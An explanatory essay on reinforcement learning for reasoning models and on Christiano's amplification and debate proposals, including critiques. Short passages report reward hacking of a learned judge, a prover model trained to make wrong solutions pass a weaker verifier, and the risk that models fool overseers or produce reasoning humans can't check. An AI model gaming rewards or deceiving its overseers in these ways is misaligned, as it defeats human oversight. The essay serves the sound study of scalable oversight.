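The Chinese company DeepSeek tested this by training a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning straight after pretraining. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. Their supplement adds that the solutions people write often leave out the checking and reconsidering that went into them. A polished proof, for example, gives a model nothing to copy from the attempts its author abandoned.

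R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each training question. It earned a reward if the final answer was correct, and another for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. Nothing in the reward depended on how it reasoned. The training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), scores each answer against the others in its group:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

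Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

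R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. The final score is well above the average for human competitors. The model's answers also became much longer. It increasingly went back over its work and tried other approaches, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common.

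Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero started from a model that had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out that R1-Zero had merely picked up another system's reasoning, Guo and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the same examination, compared with 7.9% for the version that Qwen's developers had trained conventionally.

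Copying still worked better than trial and error for a small model with a good enough teacher. Guo and colleagues trained one 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning alone and another to reproduce solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. The first scored 47.0% on AIME and the second 72.6%. But DeepSeek-R1 owed much of its own ability to reinforcement learning, so the result supports copying a better reasoner rather than copying people.

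### The price of a consistent language

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-solution. Nothing in its reward discouraged this. When Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1, they first had the base model copy a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They then added a reward equal to the share of the solution's words that were in the intended language.

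They tested the effect of this language reward in a separate experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning as training went on, whereas the reward kept the language consistent. The reward made little difference to accuracy in mathematics but slightly lowered it in programming.

The experiment directly measured how much capability a developer gives up to keep a model's steps readable, and the loss was small. But the model it used had already learned to write readable solutions, so the result may understate the loss for a model like R1-Zero. Also, a solution can be entirely in English and still be impossible to follow.

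The scores at each stage of DeepSeek-R1's training give a rougher picture.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese school olympiad 2024 | Graduate-level science | Competitive programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 50.0% |
| Base model after copying readable examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% | 57.5% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% | 63.5% |
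| Final DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The final model's answers were easier to read and it was much better at programming, but it never recovered R1-Zero's scores on the olympiad or the science questions. Training for readability may be part of the reason, but the model also trained on writing, general questions and human preferences, and any of these could have affected its scores.

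### Solving a problem once in a hundred attempts

R1-Zero's gain on AIME could mean that it learned to solve problems that had been beyond the base model. It could also mean that the base model already solved them occasionally and that training made it do so reliably. To distinguish the two, researchers use *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

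1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

In a hypothetical test with two problems, a base model solves the first in 40% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts but never solves the second.

| Attempts allowed | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 45% |
| 10 | 59% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model does more than twice as well with a single attempt. But with a hundred attempts, the base model nearly always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one.

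In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. In mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when *k* was small, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as *k* grew. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. In another experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

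Nearly all the AIME problems that a model could solve after trial-and-error training were ones its base model could also solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what this training can achieve. Copying solutions from a stronger model, however, raised pass@k at every *k*, because those solutions contained methods that the weaker model lacked.

A model with hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. Among the AIME problems they could judge, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of six, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing doesn't explain the programming results either, because a guess will almost never pass a full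 set of tests. Luck therefore probably doesn't explain most of the base models' rare successes, although the number of problems checked by reading was tiny.

The result also depends on how the model is trained. Yue and colleagues found that a small KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from its base, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, though one might expect it to preserve the base model's variety. Having the model write 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still eventually overtook it. The researchers left open whether much more training would change this.

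### Longer training and the results of 2026

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) argued in *ProRL* that when reinforcement learning runs for long enough on varied tasks, a model can solve problems that its base model fails even with many attempts. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the results as mixed. The range of problems that models could solve kept growing on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, but levelled off on others.

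A related NVIDIA report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), explains how to keep such a long run going. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems in five areas, using roughly 16,000 GPU hours. They used a small KL penalty but periodically replaced its reference policy with a recent copy of the model being trained. In the ideal case, a reset followed by a second full round of training has the same effect as halving the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. With repeated resets, the penalty limits how fast the model moves away from its starting point, but not how far it eventually goes. DeepSeek also replaced the reference policy every 400 steps when training R1-Zero.

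With one attempt per problem (pass@1), the NVIDIA model improved by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 54.8 in logic puzzles. Those gains are large, but pass@1 can't show whether the model learned something new.

Several studies from 2026 support Yue and colleagues, some more strongly than others. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states flatly that reinforcement learning "sharpens" and "does not expand". In its test of 30 problems, pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, a difference of one problem.

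Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, offer better evidence about where the gain comes from. They had a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used the trained version's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions. The base model alone solved 10.0% of the problems on a single attempt, the trained model 19.3%, and the combination 18.4%. Making the base model start its answer with "Alright", as the trained model always did, raised its score to 13.2%.

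The trained model therefore wrote mostly what its base model would have written, except at a few decisions. But those decisions had large effects because everything after them followed from them. The combined solutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

Low-temperature sampling, which let chess models outplay the people they copied, recovered only part of this gain. On half of the problems, always choosing the most probable token raised the base model's accuracy from about 10% to 15%, while the trained model reached 23%. A more elaborate method, which favours whole solutions that are probable under the base model, did no better. So "sharpening" can't just mean giving the most probable answer more often, since some of the choices that helped were not the base model's most probable ones.

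Other studies found that some problems became solvable during training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable, but the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others. The total number of solvable problems may therefore not rise even when the model learns to solve new ones.

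*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model solves very rarely. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so the problem counts as within its reach. But a training group of 16 answers has only a 15% chance of containing a success. In the other 85% of groups, the problem contributes nothing to training, while training on easier problems keeps changing the same network and may wipe out the rare solution.

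Yue and colleagues suggested that models might gain more if they could act over several turns and see the results. *KARL* (2026), which trained agents to answer questions by doing research, found some support for this. Reinforcement learning raised the best score among *k* attempts at every *k*, and the agents solved some questions they had never solved before.

### Watching a model invent a shortcut

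In most of these studies, nobody knows exactly what was in the base model's pretraining data, so a method that looks new may have come from that data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an invented puzzle, whose rules replace short strings of letters with single letters. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and finally "a". The pretraining data contained only single replacements, one after another. In reinforcement learning, the model was rewarded for reducing a long string to one particular letter.

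The researchers limited each answer to 256 tokens, too few to finish the harder problems one replacement at a time. On the two hardest groups of problems, the pretrained model failed in all 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine replacements, for example by going from "bae" to "a" in one step. Training first improved the model's ordinary replacements. Combined ones became common only later, and the model then reused those that worked.

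The reward didn't depend on whether the intermediate steps were valid, so the model could have learned to cheat by writing false replacements, but it wrote them less and less often.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then ran a similar experiment on simplifying logic circuits with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model. They tested it on four groups of 40 circuits that were too long to simplify one step at a time. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterward, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 in the four groups within 16 attempts. It also correctly used one kind of shortcut that nobody had demonstrated and no training problem had required.

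This is the clearest evidence that an outcome reward can produce a method that wasn't in the training data. But the problems were hard only because of the limit on length. The pretrained model had already learned every rule, and with a higher limit it might have solved many of the problems the slow way. Training combined known steps into a faster procedure, much as a mathematician turns a long argument into a lemma. A person can still check each combined step by working through the replacements it stands for, so the procedure is recognisable in the loosest of the three senses.

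The shortcuts also depended on the model's pretraining data. When that data contained many replacements but few long runs of them, reinforcement learning didn't reliably produce shortcuts.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on whether the model already has the necessary basic skills and how often it combines them into a complete solution. Reinforcement learning can make occasional success reliable, but a model that has the skills and almost never combines them earns no reward and learns nothing. In the paper's experiments, outcome rewards alone helped only models that already succeeded sometimes. The other models also made large gains from outcome rewards once researchers had shown them how to combine the skills.

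This account fits most of the evidence and gives human examples a clear purpose. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that when none of a model's attempts at a problem is correct, the model needs outside help, such as a sequence of gradually harder problems. Demonstrations gave the same kind of help to the robots that learned to fit memory modules.

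Most of these experiments used models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, and all of them used problems with known answers. So they don't show how capable the largest models can become. The new mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 is better evidence of that.

### Why checking can beat copying

It is not obvious why reinforcement learning should work better than copying when both start from the same human data. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly on it. The reward model contains no information that wasn't in those choices. In theory, training the language model directly on the choices should work at least as well, and it is much simpler.

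Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, attribute the advantage to good answers being easier to recognise than to produce. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, takes less skill than solving one. If a simple rule is enough to recognise good answers, the learner needs only enough data to find that rule, and can then practise against it as much as needed.

A textbook bound shows why this saves data. The number of examples needed to choose reliably among a finite set of candidates grows with the logarithm of the set's size. If there are a billion possible policies but only a thousand plausible rules for checking, finding the right rule takes about a third as much data as finding the right policy, because the natural logarithm of a thousand is 6.9 and that of a billion is 20.7. The learner then has to consider only policies that do well under one of those thousand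 rules.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when producing an answer is as easy as judging it. Swamy and colleagues tested this by having models write two-word summaries. Reinforcement learning no longer did better than learning directly from people's choices.

In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur and colleagues (2025) compare a model that copies successful solutions with one that can try its own and learn from a verifier which ones work. They prove that the copying model falls further behind as solutions get longer and training data grows, provided that the correct solutions vary a good deal and the base model has a reasonable chance of doing noticeably better than its own average.

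The first condition hurts the model that copies examples, because that model has to reproduce the whole range of solutions, including the long-winded ones. A model with a verifier can settle on one approach that works. The second condition means there are successes for the model with a verifier to find. If a base model almost never does better than usual, the verifier has no successes to identify. *Primitives and Paths* found the same difficulty by experiment.

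Abdulsalam and colleagues used a letter puzzle to show another disadvantage of copying. They compared GRPO with a method that trains the model to imitate only its own successful answers. Imitation improved faster at first but levelled off, while GRPO kept improving. Models trained with either method tried plenty of shortcuts, but those trained by imitation kept many more invalid ones.

This happens because imitation uses only the successes. Suppose 4 of 16 answers succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the failures. Imitation trains the model to copy those 2 successes, including the shortcut. GRPO gives each success a weight of 1.73 and each failure a weight of −0.58, so the shortcut's total is 2 × 1.73 − 9 × 0.58, or about −1.7. The shortcut therefore becomes less common, even though no one labeled which step was wrong.

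These arguments depend on a verifier that the model can't fool. For this reason, Guo and colleagues avoided learned judges when training R1-Zero. When they did use one to reward helpfulness, the reward went up while the model got worse at competitive programming.

### Grading the steps or the answer

An overseer can grade each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared the two methods on school arithmetic problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Feedback on answers alone led to about as many correct answers as feedback on steps and needed far less human labour, but the reasoning behind the correct answers was wrong more often. Fixing this required feedback on steps or a reward model that had learned to imitate it. Their best system cut the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning to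 3.4%, from a previous best of 14.0%.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used harder competition problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual solution steps and trained a reward model on them. They had a language model write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and used the reward model to pick one. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote.

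Those results made step feedback look like the better choice for accuracy as well as for sound reasoning. However, Lightman and colleagues used their reward model to choose among finished solutions, not to train the language model. DeepSeek tried training a language model with step feedback and gave it up. Guo and colleagues' supplement lists three problems: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, and using a learned judge of steps can lead to reward hacking. They agree that such a judge ranks finished answers well, but found that it added too little to large-scale training to justify the extra computation.

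A model that can correct itself makes grading harder still. If it makes a mistake on line 10 and fixes it on line 40, the mistake did little harm and may have led to a useful check. DeepSeek's attempt to imitate AlphaGo's search failed because of the same difficulty. The search needs an estimate of how promising each unfinished solution is, and Guo and colleagues could not train one accurate enough to keep improving the model. Text also allows many more possible continuations than Go does.

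The advantage of grading each step over grading only the final outcome can be smaller than the number of grades suggests. A solution with 100 steps yields 100 grades instead of one, but Jia and colleagues (2025) show in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes requires at most polynomially more data than learning from steps, if the data cover the situations and actions that a good policy would need. The extra data required may grow like some power of the task's length, but not exponentially.

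A small example shows why coverage matters. Suppose each solution has two steps and its score is the sum of their values. If step A followed by step B scores 2, and A followed by step C scores 1, then B is worth 1 more than C, even though nobody graded the steps separately. But if A and B always appear together, we can't tell how much each contributes, however much data we have.

The theorem removes one general argument for step feedback, but practical arguments remain. A factor that grows with the square of a task's length reaches 10,000 at 100 steps. The theorem also covers only how much reward a policy earns. It doesn't address whether the policy's reasoning is sound, or the problem of reward hacks spread over many steps, which MONA's approval of single steps is meant to prevent.

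Step feedback may be most useful where no one can check the answer. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model only on human-supervised solutions to the three easier levels of a mathematics benchmark, then used it to judge solutions to the two harder levels. A 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on the benchmark by using the reward model to help choose among 1,024 solutions.

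A reward model can judge solutions to hard problems to the extent that their steps also occur in easy ones. An overseer who can't solve a problem may still recognise a bad algebraic manipulation in a solution. Harder problems in competition mathematics often share steps with easier ones, because they mostly combine familiar techniques. If a problem needed a new kind of step, the reward model would have no basis for judging that step.

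### Solutions that people can check

Keeping reasoning in one language reduced the performance of DeepSeek's model only slightly, but making solutions easy to check can reduce performance much more. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found that training a model only to get school arithmetic problems right made its solutions harder for people to check. They then trained a strong model together with a much weaker one that judged its solutions. The strong model was trained to write both correct solutions that the weak model would accept and wrong ones that it would mistake for correct. People working under time pressure became better at judging the solutions that were meant to be correct. But the model's accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone.

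The two losses in performance differ partly because the requirements differ. Any reasoning in the right language, however obscure, could earn DeepSeek's reward. Kirchner and colleagues wanted a weaker judge to be able to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, which rules out steps that are correct but too difficult for that judge. Their figure comes from simple problems and models that are now old, so the loss for current systems could be larger or smaller.

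Later researchers have not agreed on a definition of readable reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) contrasts Kirchner and colleagues' test with others that measure whether a person can follow the text, sometimes using an AI judge instead of a person. It also warns that a solution can make sense from line to line and still leave out a crucial step that only a strong model could fill in. A developer could therefore train a model to produce fluent, orderly reasoning that a human overseer still can't check.

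## The argument that small human-style steps can add up to superhuman work

People who cannot solve a problem, or judge a finished solution to it, may still be able to handle small pieces of it. Christiano's plan for taking AI systems beyond human ability relies on this. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls the method *iterated amplification*.

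One example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. A model that copied human judgement would inherit its weaknesses, and a model trained on results would have to wait ten years for each new piece of data. But a planner can ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits into construction, maintenance and disruption, and the construction question splits into finding similar projects and working out how this one differs. Eventually the questions are small enough for a person to answer.

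### How the loop works

In *amplification*, a person answers a question with several copies of the current model as assistants. In *distillation*, the model learns to give the same answers by itself. Training repeats four steps:

1. The person reads a question and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it. A copy of the model answers the subquestion. The person asks a few more, making use of the earlier answers, and then answers the original question.
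2. A second model learns to imitate the person's part of this work, which is choosing subquestions and combining the answers.
3. The second model stands in for the person and, with the assistants, answers many more questions.
4. The first model trains on these questions and answers, and the improved version becomes the new assistant.

At the start the assistants' answers are useless, so the person can answer only easy questions. Once the model has learned to copy the person's answers, the person can use copies of the model as assistants to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns to copy those answers too. Even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one copy alone, the model still has something to learn from them.

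In one of Christiano and colleagues' toy problems, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the model has to find where an item ends up after many applications of the rule. To apply the rule 32 times, a worker asks where the item ends up after 16 applications, then asks where the resulting item ends up after 16 more. Each worker only combines two answers, but every cycle of training can double the number of applications the model can handle, from 1 to 32 in five cycles.

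AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar loop, by copying the moves its own search chose. However, it also learned from who won each finished game, and amplification has no outside score of this kind. The person's way of splitting questions and combining answers is the only standard for a good answer. If the person consistently weighs drawbacks badly, nothing in the loop will correct the error.

The finished model also doesn't have to work the way the team did. Christiano and colleagues expect it to find its own shortcuts, because dividing a problem into independent pieces is often inefficient. They write that it may solve the task "in a totally different way". The model's steps may therefore be unfamiliar, even if a person would have taken every step in the training examples.

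### A person who consults copies of themselves

Christiano described an ideal version of this arrangement in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). A man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", an acronym that is recursive like the arrangement it names.

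Hugh has to do some of the work himself for HCH to produce an answer, because if he passes every question on unchanged, every copy of him does the same. One reader of the post described a better strategy. When Hugh can't prove a conjecture, he works out three lemmas that together would prove it, and asks the machine to prove each one. Each copy does the same with its lemma, until the pieces are small enough to prove directly.

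Another reader worried that the definition allows strange solutions. If some "universal answer" persuaded anyone who read it to repeat it, a tree in which every Hugh gives that answer would fit the definition. Christiano agreed that HCH has more than one solution if the chain of questions never has to end, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

### Why Christiano and Ought moved towards approval

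The model can learn from the person and assistants by copying their answer or by proposing its own for them to rate. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares these two versions. With unlimited data, computing power and training time, the copying version leads to HCH, a tree made up entirely of people, while the approval version leads to a tree in which people alternate with models that optimize for their approval.

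Those models might contribute good ideas that no person would have had, or ideas that only sound good. Hubinger points out that if it takes a long time to find out that an idea is bad, the approval version will look more capable than it is. He finds it much harder to argue that this tree is safe. As with the strict dispatcher, the two versions are the same if people rate answers only by how close the answers are to their own.

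Christiano preferred approval mainly because of capability. Neither version can be more capable than the learning algorithm behind it, but he guessed that the approval version could probably match that algorithm's abilities and that the copying version probably couldn't. He later explained in an email discussion that the person and assistants may become too capable for the model to copy. Its closest copy may then be a poor one, just as the robot could come closest to matching a person's block-stacking by knocking the blocks over. A model that seeks approval can instead look for the best answer within its own abilities.

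Ought's reasons were partly practical. William Saunders, a researcher there, thought the approval version was easier to test with people, given how large a tree tasks require and whether experts who know a whole tree are available. He still leaned towards copying wherever it was feasible. To keep copying workable, another participant in the discussion suggested that the team simplify its answers until the model could learn them, as a teacher does for a child.

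Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments, but they expected many important applications to use a learned reward instead. A learned reward brings back the danger that the model will fool its overseer, although an overseer with capable assistants should be harder to fool than a person alone.

### How much work a tree can do

Suppose each person in the tree can ask *b* questions and the tree has *d* levels, counting the person at the top as the first. The number of workers is

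1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^(*d* − 1) = (*b*^*d* − 1) / (*b* − 1).

With ten questions per person and one day of work each, the total grows like this:

| Levels | Workers | Total working time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 day |
| 2 | 11 | 11 days |
| 4 | 1,111 | 3 years |
| 6 | 111,111 | 304 years |
| 10 | 1,111,111,111 | 3 million years |

Distillation replaces the lower levels of the tree, so nobody has to hire a billion people. Once a model has learned to give the answers of a four-level tree, a person with ten copies of it is equivalent to a five-level tree. If distillation were perfect, ten levels would take about ten rounds of training.

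Some tasks suit this arrangement very well. A person who can only say which of two holiday destinations is better can find the best of 1,024 with ten levels of comparisons. It is much less clear what the tree could do with a task that requires new ideas. A reader asked Christiano for the hardest problem he could imagine the ten-level tree solving. He guessed that it could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if workers could pass each other references to material as well as short messages. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Although the tree does 3 million years of work in total, nobody in it learns for longer than a day, and the reader replied that this isn't long enough even to become fluent in calculus.

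Mistakes can also build up from level to level. If an answer is right only when all ten of its subanswers are right, and the workers at the bottom are right 99% of the time, then the workers one level up are right about 90% of the time, and those two levels up only about 37%. Christiano and colleagues saw accuracy fall slightly with each level in their toy problems. Having several copies vote would remove only some of these mistakes, because copies of a single model probably make many of the same ones.

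### The analogy with complexity theory

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, gives a more formal reason to think that limited workers can do a great deal together. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares ways of training AI with standard classes of problems. In the table, "quickly" means in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

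| What the person does | Problems this can cover | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies the answer | Those the person can solve quickly | P |
| Judges a finished answer | Those whose answers the person can check quickly | NP |
| Judges a debate, or combines answers in a tree | Those that need only a moderate amount of memory, however long they take | PSPACE |

In a debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person decides which one won. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play, a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, even though the judge can only do quick calculations. They expect amplification to have similar power in theory, because PSPACE also has a definition in terms of trees of subproblems.

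For example, a group of workers could count the prime numbers up to about a billion by dividing up the task. The first worker splits the range in half, asks two others to count the primes in one half each, and adds their results. Those two do the same with their halves, and after 30 rounds of splitting, every piece is a single number. Each worker does at most one addition or one primality test, but together they test about a billion numbers.

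A debate settles the same question by following only one branch. Alice states the total and the count for each half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They repeat this with that half, and after 30 rounds they are arguing about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check.

This result rests on assumptions that real people and AI systems don't meet. The theorem replaces the person with an algorithm that never makes mistakes. It also assumes that the AI systems have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find which half is wrong. And it covers only questions that someone can state precisely. Irving and colleagues call their arguments "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude that, at least in theory, the abilities of the AI systems would limit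 progress before the judge's did.

### Workers who don't understand what they are doing

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, challenged Christiano's plan by asking how a tree of imagined workers could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that relies on second derivatives. Each worker would last one day, start with only arithmetic, and be able to learn algebra by the end of the day. A worker might grasp second derivatives by thinking about acceleration. Yudkowsky knew of no such everyday analogy for Hessian-free optimisation, and he doubted that people without calculus would come up with one good enough for engineering.

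The workers could still produce superhuman work by following rules without understanding them. Any computer program breaks down into steps such as "if the symbol is 1, write 0 and move left", which a person can carry out without knowing what the program does. Enough workers could run a powerful AI program by hand. Yudkowsky compared this to the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but follows written rules well enough to hold a conversation in it. He added that the man could not use the conversation to order the food he likes. Similarly, the workers' good intentions would not influence a plan that none of them understood.

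The workers may never reach the most advanced ideas if they only do work they understand. The tree may be very capable if they do work they don't understand, but then their being decent people is no longer enough to make it safe.

Christiano agreed that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole. He argued that harmful behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimisation. He aimed to start with weak agents that do no optimisation of those kinds, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. On capability, he accepted that a tree could do no better than one person with unlimited time to think. But he expected that even people with only a short time would eventually reach good enough answers. He thought the disagreement came down to how far people can divide up intellectual work, and he wanted to test this on concrete tasks.

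His reply explains what would make a tree safe, but not who would notice if it stopped being safe. A new way of combining answers might introduce a harmful search for results, and perhaps no single worker would see enough of the search to recognize the harm.

### Recognisable steps and an opaque whole

Every step of HCH is recognisable in the strictest sense, because a person takes it. But the whole may still be incomprehensible.

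Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. The debate narrows to whether a certain "free functor" is unique. Both sides agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who has never heard of functors and has no idea what the proof is about can still see that the conclusion follows, and can correctly decide who is right.

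Irving and colleagues also consider a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. Their theorem still holds for such a judge, but they suspect people would judge less well this way. In the delivery example, a dispatcher who sees only one stop at a time might approve all forty without noticing that the van will finish on the far side of the city with an empty tank.

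An exact copy of a trustworthy person would at least not plan anything that the person wouldn't, and Yudkowsky found this the most promising part of Christiano's work. He illustrated the alternative, rewarding an AI for results, with a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. It is easy to reward an AI for writing such a program, but much harder to make sure that the program doesn't also use the computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals.

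However, Yudkowsky thought that copying a person exactly might be harder than outperforming them. It is easier to build a program that beats the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku than one whose moves a scholar couldn't tell from Shusaku's. Christiano agreed that perfect copies were implausible. He planned to have a more capable overseer inspect each model's reasoning, and to use methods for finding the situations in which a model would behave worst. Both were unsolved problems, and both involve much more than having people check one step at a time.

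People in an organisation can achieve together what none of them could alone, and often nobody there understands everything the organisation does. Christiano and colleagues treat this as evidence for their central assumption. They argue that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people, because the copies have no conflicting interests and don't all have to work at once. But unlike the workers in Christiano's tree, people in an organisation learn on the job, often for decades.

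### Can a copy of a person learn as the person does?

Byrnes discussed this difference in two posts in March 2026. People's brains change as they learn, and training changes a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A language model's weights usually stay fixed once its training ends. Byrnes argues that a model with fixed weights can't reproduce how a person changes over a long period of learning, even if it has seen many examples of people learning.

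Byrnes thinks a model can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of introductory category theory. But it can't imitate Joe's learning process well enough to take him through years of building a new field that is absent from the training data. An imaginary computer with unlimited power could do this by finding and running the same learning process. A real network would have to use its temporary activations to simulate another system whose weights change over millions of steps, which Byrnes thinks is hopeless in practice.

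Byrnes illustrated this in the comments with a model whose developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from the training data. They then give the finished model several linear algebra textbooks as part of its input. He predicts that the model could not answer difficult questions that go beyond the books, or develop the subject further.

A language model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. Someone learning about eigenvectors from a textbook must first understand matrices, then matrix multiplication. Byrnes argues that a newcomer needs more of these successive steps than the layers allow. The model's weights don't change between tokens, so it has to work out the textbook's meaning again for each one. A human student can spend weeks on the book, and sentences that meant nothing at first later make sense because her brain has changed.

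No one has run this experiment, and several commenters thought the prediction too confident.

One commenter objected that the model can write notes. After working out that a matrix can represent a transformation, it can write this down in whatever words are easiest for it to use, and its early layers can process the note when producing the next token. Byrnes replied that if no textbook could teach a newcomer eigenvectors in a single pass, the model's notes couldn't either. The commenter answered that reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations suited to itself, try several, and recognize when one hadn't worked. He also doubted that automating AI research would require anything as deep as inventing linear algebra, since existing fields supply most of the ideas.

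Other readers wondered whether a long enough context, meaning the text a model can take in at once, could hold the whole learning process. One commenter replied that more text doesn't add more layers. He saw the limit as a feature of the transformer, today's standard network design, rather than of imitation itself. A network that carried a large internal memory from each step to the next might learn for much longer. Another commenter reported a very small example in which he trained such a network to imitate a simple learning rule over 50 rounds of choosing between slot machines, and it kept learning successfully up to round 100.

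Several replies proposed changing the weights. Sakana AI had recently trained a network to read a document and produce a small set of weight changes for a language model. Developers can also train each new model on the successful work of the last one. Byrnes did not think Sakana's method amounted to the open-ended learning he had in mind. More generally, he said that if a system learns by repeatedly updating its weights, the learning comes from the updates and not from imitation, so his argument doesn't rule out such a system.

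Iterated amplification updates the model's weights in every round, so the argument about fixed models applies to each worker during a task but not to the loop as a whole. If a tree managed to work out the basics of linear algebra, distillation could put them into the next model's weights, and the next tree could start from there.

To reject the loop as well, Byrnes needs the stronger claim he made in the comments, where he said he doesn't believe that a closed group of language models can develop useful new concepts and train them into itself. A reader pointed to a recent system that seemed to make mathematical progress in this way. Byrnes objected that it relied on a computer program to check its proofs, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one, but he left the question open. Amplification has no proof checker for most subjects, so it would need the workers' own judgement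 to tell useful new concepts from useless ones.

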